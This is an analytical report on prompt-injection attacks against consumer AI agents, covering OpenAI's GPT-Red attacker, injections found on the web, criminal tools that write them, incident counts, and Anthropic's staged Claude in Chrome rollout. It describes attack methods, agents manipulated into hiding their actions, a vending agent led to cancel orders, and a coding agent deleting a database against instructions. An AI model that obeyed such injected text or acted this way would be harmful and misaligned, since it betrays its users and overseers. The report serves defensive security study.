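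Stricter limits would block more routes of attack but make the agent less useful. Lee and colleagues describe an agent whose sandbox blocked all network access, which prevents data theft but also stops the agent from downloading anything the user needs.

### Retraining the model

In adversarial training, a developer gives a model tasks that contain injection attacks and rewards it for ignoring the attacks and finishing the tasks. This changes the numbers inside the model that determine how likely each response is, so the model becomes less likely to obey text that resembles the training attacks. Unlike a patch, it adds no rule that forbids the action the attacker wants. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) worry in *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper, that a model trained on a limited set of attacks will learn to resist only those.

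Retraining can make an attack much less successful without stopping it entirely. In one attack, the attacker writes text in the style of the model's private reasoning, and the model treats it as its own thinking, the confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a company post published with the paper, such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model trained to resist them.

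Retraining also makes it harder to check the repair. If an attack used to work half the time, there is a one-in-eight chance that it will fail three times in a row after an update that did nothing. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row. The tester should also vary the wording, because the model may have learned to refuse only the original text. Few outsiders will do all this by hand in a consumer product.

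Publishing an attack is riskier when the flaw is in an AI agent than when it is in ordinary software. A published attack can't harm users who have installed a code patch, but after an agent is retrained, the same text may still work on a few of the agents that read it. The finder therefore has no clearly safe date on which to publish.

Only some companies can retrain the model their agent uses. The makers of the 63 email applications can't alter GPT, Gemini or Claude, so they can either add safeguards or wait for the model's developer to act. This may be one reason so many of those flaws went unfixed, though Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a check with the mail server would have helped a great deal.

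### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI makes both its agents and the models behind them, so it can use all three kinds of repair. In December 2025 it described what it calls a rapid response loop for Atlas, meant to find and repair weaknesses before attackers discover them. Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, told Fortune (2025) that the company was investing heavily in such methods "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

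The loop starts with a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. It chose this method because a harmful task such as a bank transfer takes many steps, and whether the attack worked is clear only at the end.

The attacker then refines its injections against the simulated copy of the agent, whose private reasoning it can read. That reasoning can show what made the agent suspicious, which is more useful to the attacker than learning only that an injection failed. OpenAI found that the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

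OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that still work on the current version. In December it sent a model trained this way to all Atlas users. Engineers also use the records of successful attacks to find where to improve the monitoring and the instructions around the model.

OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the December update, so nobody outside the company could tell how much safer Atlas had become.

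### The same loop before release

Every step in this loop before the final rollout can happen without users, as OpenAI's later work shows. GPT-Red, the attacker OpenAI described in July 2026, learned from tasks the company already used to train its agents, such as browsing, reading email and writing code. In each task, the attacker could change something the agent would read, such as a single email or file.

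GPT-Red trained alongside the models it attacked. It earned a reward when an attack worked on a defending model, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its task. In smaller experiments with this method, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist a trick, then rose again as the attacker found another. Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker facing only one defender often settled on a narrow range of attacks, so they used many defenders with different weaknesses. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models, which puts it out of reach for most developers, including volunteer projects like OpenClaw.

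OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. It also tested GPT-Red on a copy of the Gray Swan competition's scenarios. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

Attacks developed in simulation can work on a real product. An AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and took requests from staff by chat message. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI learned of these flaws from a working agent without exposing the public to the attack. It reported them, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

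### How much the repairs have achieved

GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the dataset from the 2025 Gray Swan competition. It did worse when Wallace and colleagues tested it with GPT-Red's strongest attacks and kinds of task that they had left out of the training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks are the main danger for someone whose agent reads mail and web pages.

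GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted attacks much better than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a success rate of 0.21% for indirect attacks in the company's own test, one-eighteenth of Sol's rate. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

These two ratios measure different things, since one counts single attempts and the other counts runs of 15. There is good reason to give Gray Swan's figure more weight, because its attacks came from outside OpenAI. OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red method and also used GPT-Red for its internal test, so the model had already been trained against similar attacks. OpenAI also notes that Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so retraining may not account for all of the improvement. A determined attacker's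 chances of success fell considerably but did not reach zero.

### What only real use adds

OpenAI could have run the December search on Atlas before the October launch if its attacker was ready by then, or delayed the launch by two months if it wasn't. OpenAI was already repairing flaws before release. VentureBeat reports that before ChatGPT agent launched in July 2025, outside testers submitted 110 attacks on it, 16 of them exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and engineers deployed fixes.

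The search for new classes of injection may never end. If OpenAI had waited until December to release Atlas, its attacker might have found another class in February. But a company can decide in advance when to stop, for example when new classes become rare or when attack success rates fall below a stated level. OpenAI's account of the loop gave no such threshold for releasing Atlas.

Real use can reveal problems that simulated attacks miss. A simulation covers only what its designers put into it, and GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images or build up over several exchanges. It also searched for text that would mislead a model, not for flaws in the browser's design, such as the way Atlas's address bar confused web addresses with commands. Outsiders found that flaw after launch, though invited testers with early access might have found it too. Ordinary use also shows how often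 a safeguard blocks legitimate work, but a company can learn a good deal about that from its staff or from volunteers in a pilot.

The hardest thing to learn before release is what real attackers will do. Criminals may choose methods that no tester tried and ignore weaknesses that researchers consider serious. A developer can learn this only once the product has users worth attacking. OpenAI says it looks for signs of attacks across its products and can feed the techniques it observes back into its cycle of testing and repair. Some users may still be harmed before the repair arrives.

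## What attackers have done with released agents

People have put a good deal of text on the web that is meant to hijack AI agents, but there is little evidence so far that it has harmed consumers much. From weakest to strongest, the kinds of evidence of harm are hostile text on a web page, an attempt against a particular product, a confirmed compromise, and a measured loss. Nearly all the published numbers are for the weaker kinds.

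### Hostile text on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. A review of the matches confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387.

In the crawl, site operators had placed 81% of the injections themselves, and most injections were not attempts to rob anyone. The most common one tells a model to return random numbers, presumably to spoil the output of programs that copy the site. Others are meant to expose bots or make AI tools praise a business. The researchers also tested the injections on 13 models as they summarised pages. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received only a page's plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%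 when the page kept its structure.

Google, which makes agents itself, ran a similar search in 2026 and also found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI tools away. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Attempts to steal data were few and crude. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

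Both searches checked public pages for familiar phrases. They would probably have missed Zenity's attack on Comet, because it began with a private calendar invitation. The searches therefore provide little evidence about the attacks that should worry consumers most.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 22 techniques that attackers have used to hide or word instructions to AI systems in web pages. One scam page, which advertised military glasses, contained 24 injection attempts and illustrates most of the techniques. Its author wanted an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the scam. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker, and the target was a company's system rather than an agent released to consumers.

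Some of the 12 other cases in the report would threaten a consumer's agent. One injection, found on two websites, was meant to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another was meant to make an agent buy running shoes. But Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which attacks succeed, so a hidden instruction for an AI system to delete its database rates as "critical" even if no system followed it. The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 doesn't give the total behind these percentages, though it lists 16 web addresses where it found injections. Palo Alto Networks sells web filtering, a secure browser and protection for AI systems, and the report's opening summary recommends all three.

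Forcepoint, another security vendor, found ten live prompt injections aimed at fraud, data destruction and theft of access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Its researcher Mayur Sewani said that a browser agent that can only summarise is low-risk. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* combines the Google and Forcepoint findings and describes a web filling up with "traps" for agents. However, Google counted only the traps and had no figure for how many agents were caught in them.

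### Attempts against products

Check Point sells software that inspects prompts sent to its customers' AI systems and flags malicious ones. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* states that detections of long malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, while the rate for short ones stayed about the same. The company's July summary puts the May figure at nearly 1% of observed prompts, which implies about 0.2% in March.

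Check Point inferred from their length that these were indirect injections, since an agent that reads web pages and documents passes long stretches of text to its model. The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. A change in the detector or in the mix of customers could also have changed the figure, and three months is a short time. A detection doesn't show that the attack would have worked. Check Point acknowledges that the report's examples of hijacked consumer browsers, including Zenity's attack on Comet, are controlled tests.

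The report also argues that indirect injection has moved "from proof-of-concept to routine use", citing the count by Khodayari and colleagues. Their study is weak evidence for this, given who placed most of the injections and how seldom models obeyed them.

A May bulletin from Check Point Research (2026) mentions that researchers had identified phishing campaigns that use indirect injection. Sending hostile text to chosen people is closer to an attack on real users, and a clearer sign of intent, than hiding a line on a website. The bulletin doesn't show that anyone's agent followed the injected instructions.

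Attackers also target the ordinary software around models. Check Point reports that GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, recorded about 91,000 sessions probing language-model systems in one quarter. Like the intruders who attacked OpenClaw's gateway, attackers who find an exposed server may not need to mislead a model.

Some criminals use agents to attack other people. According to Check Point, one operator used commercial AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The operator put hacking instructions in a file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session, so every session followed them. The harm was serious, but the agent was working for its own user, so better resistance to strangers' instructions would not have prevented it.

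### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have begun selling tools that write prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes subscription tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Sellers advertise them on closed forums from about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) and Cybersecurity Dive covered these tools in August 2026.

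The calendar tool is the most worrying one for consumers. Some calendars add an invitation before the user accepts it, so an agent may read an attacker's instructions in the invitation while summarising the week's meetings. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation contains instructions to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions.

Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls the techniques "still experimental" and had not seen hidden-text email attacks used regularly or at scale. It also doubts that an agent would process the text that one tool places inside a PDF. An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but criminals have bought poor tools before. Check Point describes how the market for unrestricted criminal chatbots such as WormGPT grew, then shrank as users found them technically weak. Even so, a working generator would let people who can't write injections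 themselves try them.

### Confirmed victims

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly reported events involving AI agents and similar systems. It records harm only if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. In 336 of the records, a system built on generative AI took the action itself.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
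|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw or threat that researchers or vendors disclosed | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 242 of the 336 records but only three of the 81 that involved real harm. Rehberger's blog was the first source for 75 records, none of which involved real harm. The number of published attacks is therefore a very poor measure of the danger.

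The catalogue covers business systems and deliberate misuse of agents, and one record can represent a campaign with many victims, so the 44 harmful attacks are not a count of consumers harmed. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent security, warn that their numbers can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. It identified 72 with real-world harm, and in 62 of those nobody had attacked the agent. In the best-known case, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025, even though the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission.

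That leaves ten harmful incidents with an attacker, or 14%, compared with 54% (44 of 81) in the registry. Different rules for what to include probably explain much of the gap, but it is wide enough that neither share should be relied on much. In both collections, agents caused plenty of harm without an attacker. Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents offline and ran five current models on them. Every model caused more harm in the versions without an attacker than in those with prompt injections. A defence that looks for injected instructions can't prevent such accidents, because they don't involve any.

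The clearest count of confirmed victims comes from a 2026 research demonstration, listed by Kumar and colleagues, in which outside code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. The published figures for ClawHub's malicious add-ons don't include a number of victims.

There is no total for money lost. Kumar and colleagues had a field for financial loss but left it out of their analysis because too few sources covered it. The attackers who stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 hijacked Binance's own AI tool, so the theft is not evidence about consumer releases. None of these reports includes a count of consumers who lost money or data because a criminal's injection took over their agent.

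### Why the count may be too low

Such victims might not know what had happened, since an injection can make the agent hide what it did, as in the Gray Swan competition. If a thief used the landlord's tenancy agreement two months later, the landlord would have no reason to connect the fraud with her agent. The attacker could remove the most obvious clue by writing an invitation that makes the agent delete the instructions afterwards.

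Even an expert may struggle to reconstruct an attack on an agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of a compromised agent should contain. A chatbot failure may involve only one question and one answer, but an investigator of an agent may need every tool call, every message between components, and every change to the agent's memory, because an instruction planted in memory can take effect long after the agent read it. The EU's AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a slow compromise could last longer than the logs are kept. The law also doesn't specify that the logs must cover tool calls or memory.

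Consumers rarely have such logs. The company that runs the agent is more likely to have them, but it isn't always required to report what it finds. Public catalogues also have gaps. Kumar and colleagues, for example, searched in English, so they may have missed attacks reported only in other languages.

### Why the threat may be overstated

A criminal who wants someone's email has easier ways to get it than hijacking their agent. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and tampered software to sophisticated attacks on models. That research dates from 2023 and 2024, before most consumer agents existed, but Proofpoint gives a similar explanation for what it sees now, saying that attackers have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. In May, Check Point's bulletin relayed an FBI warning about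 a phishing kit that gives criminals lasting access to a victim's Microsoft email and files, even when the account has extra login checks.

An injection on a web page also works only if the right agent reads it during the right task. Suppose, for illustration, that a poisoned page receives 100,000 visits and 1% are from agents. If 10% of those agents can reach the account the attacker wants, and the attack works on 2% of those, it succeeds twice. The argument is weaker for emails and invitations, which an attacker can send straight to people likely to use a particular agent.

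Reporting errors can also make the danger seem greater than it is. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

Some thefts have probably gone unnoticed, but a large wave of unnoticed thefts seems less likely. One landlord might never trace a fraud to her AI agent, but thousands of similar frauds among users of one product would give the company, banks and outside investigators many chances to spot the pattern.

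### Whether researchers get there first

The public record on prompt injection against consumer agents fits the claim that researchers usually find attacks before attackers use them. Google found that attackers had not adopted researchers' 2025 attacks at scale. Zenity had published its calendar attack on Comet by March 2026, five months before news sites reported that criminals were selling a tool for making malicious invitations.

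The record would look much the same if attackers had often found flaws before researchers did, though. Unlike researchers, attackers mostly don't publish what they find, so an attacker who discovered Comet's email flaw a week before Brave did would probably have left no public trace. On ClawHub, researchers had little or no lead over attackers.

Where researchers are ahead of attackers, it may be more because attackers have had little interest than because companies fix flaws quickly. Comet's file-theft flaw stayed open for 114 days after Zenity reported it, long enough for a motivated criminal to find it too. Google expects interest to grow, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper. If it does, delays that have done little visible harm so far would become much more dangerous.

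Companies could test the claim properly by searching their logs, after each report, for earlier uses of the same technique and publishing what they found. OpenAI said it had seen no attempts to use LayerX's disputed memory attack on real users. If companies routinely published such results, including cases where an attacker came first, outsiders could work out how often researchers find a technique before attackers use it.

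## What a staged rollout can and cannot show

A developer can't know before release what attackers will do, but it can limit how many people face the risk while it finds out. In a staged rollout, the developer releases an agent in steps and decides at each step whether to go further. Anthropic did this with its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, which began with 1,000 users and reached general release a year later. Perplexity released its browser, Comet, to a much larger group within a few months, and OpenAI did so with its browser, Atlas, on the first day.

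### Users, powers and autonomy

A developer can widen a rollout by admitting more users, giving the agent more powers (such as opening banking sites or uploading files), or letting it do more without asking permission. Keeping the number of users small limits how many people a successful attack can harm, and restricting the agent's powers limits the harm to each person. Requiring the agent to ask permission gives the user a chance to refuse, though people who see many such requests may stop reading them.

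A staged rollout is a safeguard only if some result would stop the next stage. Otherwise, a company could widen access every month whatever happened. The developer needs to set a threshold in advance, such as a maximum attack success rate on a particular test, because after seeing the results it could pick one the agent already meets. Outsiders can hold the developer to the threshold only if it is public. The developer also needs monitoring that would detect a compromised user, and a way to withdraw the agent or switch off a feature quickly.

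### A pilot with 1,000 users

Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension that reads pages, clicks and types, using whatever accounts the user is logged in to. Anthropic gave it to 1,000 subscribers on its expensive Max plan on 26 August 2025.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a rollout that limited who could test the agent, which sites it could visit and what it could do without permission. Anthropic wanted testers it could trust, whose computers held no safety-critical or otherwise sensitive information. It blocked some sites, including financial ones, and by default the agent asked before making a purchase, publishing anything or sharing personal data.

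Before the pilot, Anthropic had attacked the agent in 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios, using an experimental mode in which the agent asked for permission less often. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email made to look like it came from the user's employer asked for the mailbox to be cleared out, and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking. With safeguards, which included better standing instructions on handling sensitive data, the rate fell to 11.2%.

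Anthropic also tried a "challenge" set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title or in a form field that people can't see. The safeguards reduced the success rate on these from 35.7% to 0%, but Anthropic did not give the number of attempts. Five successes in 14 attempts would give a rate of 35.7%, so the set may have been small. If there were only 14 attempts, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

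Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone could build such an extension safely, although he thought Anthropic's approach was the most open-eyed he had seen. He is surely right about the rate for a product on general sale, but it is easier to defend for a pilot with 1,000 volunteers, because Anthropic had published it and made the default settings stricter than the ones it tested.

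Anthropic did not think 11.2% was good enough for a wider release and wanted to get its rates "much closer to zero" first. That phrase doesn't specify a rate, so nobody outside the company could say which result would have kept the extension at 1,000 users.

### How access widened

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* list the steps up to December 2025. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's announcement of general availability, which GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) covered on 27 August.

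| Date | Who could use it | New powers | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Reads, clicks and navigates | |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Saved commands | Long tasks continue after the user switches tabs |
| 29 September | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | Works across several tabs | Works in the background and notifies the user |
| 15 October | No change | Uploads images | |
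| 24 November | All Max subscribers | | Runs scheduled tasks; carries out an approved plan without asking again |
| 18 December | All paying subscribers | Works with Claude Code; repeats recorded tasks | |
| August 2026 | No change | | Approves actions that its own checks judge safe |

Every paying subscriber had been able to install the extension since December, so "general availability" did not open it to anyone new. The bigger change was in the agent's autonomy, and Anthropic staged part of that too. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a new version of the panel that went to the Max and Team plans first and to the cheaper Pro plan over the following weeks. For large companies, the extension stayed off until an administrator turned it on. The agent still asks before purchases and some other costly or irreversible actions.

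The agent's powers also grew in a less visible way. In the pilot, Anthropic blocked the agent from financial sites. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the agent now asks for permission before opening them, although Anthropic still strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts.

Most of the steps changed several things at once, which makes their results hard to interpret. On 16 September, Anthropic multiplied the number of users by ten and also let the agent keep working while the user looked at something else. If more users had then been compromised, Anthropic would have had to work out whether attackers had noticed the larger audience or users had stopped watching. Changing one thing at a time would have been slower but would have shown which change was responsible. The October step shows that Anthropic could give the agent a new ability without adding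 users.

Anthropic published attack success rates with the pilot, the November step and the August 2026 release. The release notes for the other steps list features and controls but no attack success rates. The largest expansion, from Max subscribers to all paying subscribers, came 24 days after the November results.

### One model, two scores

In November 2025 Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, then its newest model, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the pilot and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic cited this progress as a reason to open the extension to all Max subscribers, but warned that a 1% rate is still a meaningful risk. The rate for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that had become the extension's default in October,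 was 2.4%.

The November results already gave reason to be cautious about the August ones. In August, the pilot's safeguards cut the attack success rate by about half, from 23.6% to 11.2%. In November, what appear to be the same safeguards cut it by less than a quarter for Sonnet 4 (from 13.8% to 10.7%) and hardly at all for Opus 4.5.

By August 2026, the test that Anthropic first developed for the pilot was too easy. None of its attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired it. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers and counts only those that reach the model, since an agent sometimes doesn't open the page or message that contains the attack.

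| Published | Attacks | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025 | Four browser-specific types | Not named | 35.7% | 0% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from red-teamers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
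| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from red-teamers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

Both Opus 4.5 rows refer to the best safeguards Anthropic had in November 2025. The same model with the same generation of safeguards scored 1.4% on one set of attacks and 16.7% on another. The gap is unlikely to be chance, since each rate in the November test came from more than 2,000 attempts. Anthropic had also changed how it graded attacks and let the model reason longer before acting, but it says the new grading produces fewer false alarms, which should have lowered the rate. Most of the difference must come from the attacks.

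The safeguards look even worse than the model in this comparison. Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, they stopped more than four-fifths in the November test but about one in twenty when the attacks were stronger. Anyone who paid for the extension in December 2025 because of the 1.4% figure was relying on a filter that a better attacker could mostly get past. Better attacks were already possible then, and criminals might have had some that Anthropic's test didn't include.

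In the latest tests with the full set of safeguards, including a check on each action before the agent takes it, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successes by hand and found that they were all in low-severity scenarios. A fall from 16.7% to 0.3% or less on the same attacks is a large improvement. Newer Claude models also better resist the attacks from Gray Swan's competition, which came from outside Anthropic. But the 1.4% rate in November also looked good, and there will be a third set of attacks, so the latest rates may not hold.

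Anthropic's safety page reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests. That is about a quarter of the rate for the newer Fable 5, but the two figures come from different attacks, so they can't show which model is safer.

Anthropic ran all of these tests itself. It chose the attacks, graded the results and decided when to retire the old test while it had a product to launch. It deserves credit for publishing the 16.7% figure, which makes its earlier release look worse than any outsider could have shown. But to check the 0% figure, an outsider would need either Anthropic's attacks or new ones written by an independent team.

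A threshold of "below 1%" would therefore mean very little by itself. Opus 4.5 would have narrowly missed it against the November attacker and missed it by a wide margin against the 2026 attacks, while any model would pass an easy enough test. A useful threshold has to specify how strong the attacks are and who writes them. For example, it could set a maximum success rate for new attacks that an outside team has had a month to develop. The threshold also has to require new attacks at each step, because developers train their models on the old ones.

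### Reports that arrived during the rollout

An attack success rate can also miss a flaw completely. In late April 2026, LayerX found that Claude for Chrome trusted anything running on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, without checking which program was responsible. Another browser extension, with no special permissions, could use this to give Claude orders. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed and found that Anthropic's first fix was incomplete.

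In May Anthropic limited such outside requests to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company Manifold Security then found that an extension able to run on claude.ai could still start any of these tasks by faking a mouse click. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but it ran silently for users who had turned on "Act without asking". Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 when approval was required and 9.6 when it was not, so the same flaw was more dangerous when the agent had more autonomy.

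Manifold reported this on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report, ClaudeBleed, which it marked as resolved before 9 June. The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July and found the faulty code still there, although Manifold had proposed a one-line fix. There was no patch as of 14 July.

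An attacker can exploit the flaw only if the victim has already installed a malicious extension, which limits the danger. But it worked with every Claude model Manifold tried, because it was in the code of the Claude in Chrome extension. Anthropic could have reduced the success rate of prompt injections to zero without fixing the flaw. Researchers were still studying the same kind of weakness after the general release. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) includes Claude in Chrome among five affected products.

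A second case did involve prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* covers an attack that Zenity published in August 2026, shortly before general availability. The user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, one of which contained invisible instructions. Claude then ran code from the attacker's server. The code could copy the inbox and share every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker. Zenity also showed how to take over Slack and X accounts by having the agent pass on verification codes sent by email.

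Zenity had reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic was therefore told that an attacker could take over a user's accounts by sending an email in the same month that it opened the extension to all paying subscribers, or soon after. It classed the findings as "informative", and SecurityWeek reported that they remained unpatched. Perhaps Anthropic judged that its newer safeguards would stop most such attacks. If so, it could have shown this simply by publishing a retest of Zenity's attack.

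This is more a weakness of the gate than of the monitoring. The reports reached Anthropic, but it had never said what kind of report would pause the rollout.

### What a clean pilot proves

Suppose a pilot goes perfectly and nobody is compromised. How much does that tell the developer about a full release?

If each task independently has the same probability p of ending in a compromise, the probability of completing n tasks without a compromise is (1 − p)^n. The highest p compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

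*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude too much from a run of operations without complications. The formula works well when n is above 30. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) explains it for general readers.

Suppose 1,000 pilot users each give an agent 100 tasks, and none of the 100,000 tasks ends in a compromise. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. If the agent then goes to ten million people who also give it 100 tasks each, that rate would mean 30,000 compromises in a billion tasks. The true rate might also be zero, and the pilot can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

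Running the pilot for longer lowers the upper limit only slowly. To bring it down to 100 compromises in a billion tasks, the developer would need 30 million tasks without a compromise, or 30,000 from each of the 1,000 users.

The calculation also assumes the developer notices every compromise, including those the agent hides from its user. If monitoring catches only one compromise in ten, the upper limit rises tenfold, to 300,000 compromises in a billion tasks.

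Anthropic looked for testers without sensitive setups and recommended that they keep to trusted sites and avoid financial, legal and medical ones. That was the right way to treat volunteers, but it makes their record a poor guide to what happens when ordinary subscribers give the agent access to their whole inbox. Anthropic's announcements in November 2025 and August 2026 don't include the number of tasks users completed or real attacks they met, so outsiders can't do even the simple version of this calculation for Claude in Chrome.

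### Attackers who wait

A deeper problem with applying the formula to attacks is that attacks on an agent probably become more common as more people use it, whereas surgical complications do not become more common because more hospitals adopt an operation.

The rate of compromise is the probability that a task meets an attack multiplied by the probability that the attack succeeds. If one task in a million meets an attack during the pilot, and 10% of attacks succeed, the expected number of compromises in 100,000 tasks is 0.01, so the pilot has a 99% chance of ending without any. If wide release then attracts criminals, and one task in 1,000 meets an attack, a billion tasks will produce 100,000 compromises. That is more than three times the supposed upper limit, even though the agent is as secure as before.

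The formula isn't wrong here. It gives a limit for the conditions of the pilot, and the release changed them.

Criminals have good reason to ignore a pilot. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop and each hijacked account is worth $50. The attacker needs 200 victims to break even, which is a fifth of the users in a pilot of 1,000 people but only one in 5,000 among a million users. Any fixed cost has the same effect. An attacker who has already found a weakness has another reason to wait, because using it on pilot users would show it to the developer when the developer is watching most closely.

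A pilot with few attacks is weak evidence that attacks will stay rare. It is better evidence of how likely an attack is to succeed, but only if somebody attacks the agent on purpose. A developer could plant harmless test injections in the pages and messages that consenting testers' agents read, then count how many work. This would measure security under real conditions without waiting for criminals, but only against the attacks that the developer thought to plant.

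Pilots are much better at finding failures that don't depend on an attacker, such as an agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong file. An attacker may wait for the general release, but these failures can occur at any time. Pilots also let a developer study what users do. Anthropic wanted to learn about unsafe behaviour and which permission controls people needed, and 1,000 people are plenty for that.

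Attackers may also wait at any later step of the rollout. If 10,000 users have no trouble, that may only mean attackers have little interest in a product that small. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the last step, when the developer can no longer limit the number of victims by delaying the next one.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic set a much stricter limit on access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that this skill could help people defend software or attack it. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of organisations, on condition that they use it solely for cybersecurity.

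Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

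In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) approves of the restriction, although he had been scathing about the Chrome pilot. He also quotes Anthropic's plan to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, which is a way of staging a rollout by capability.

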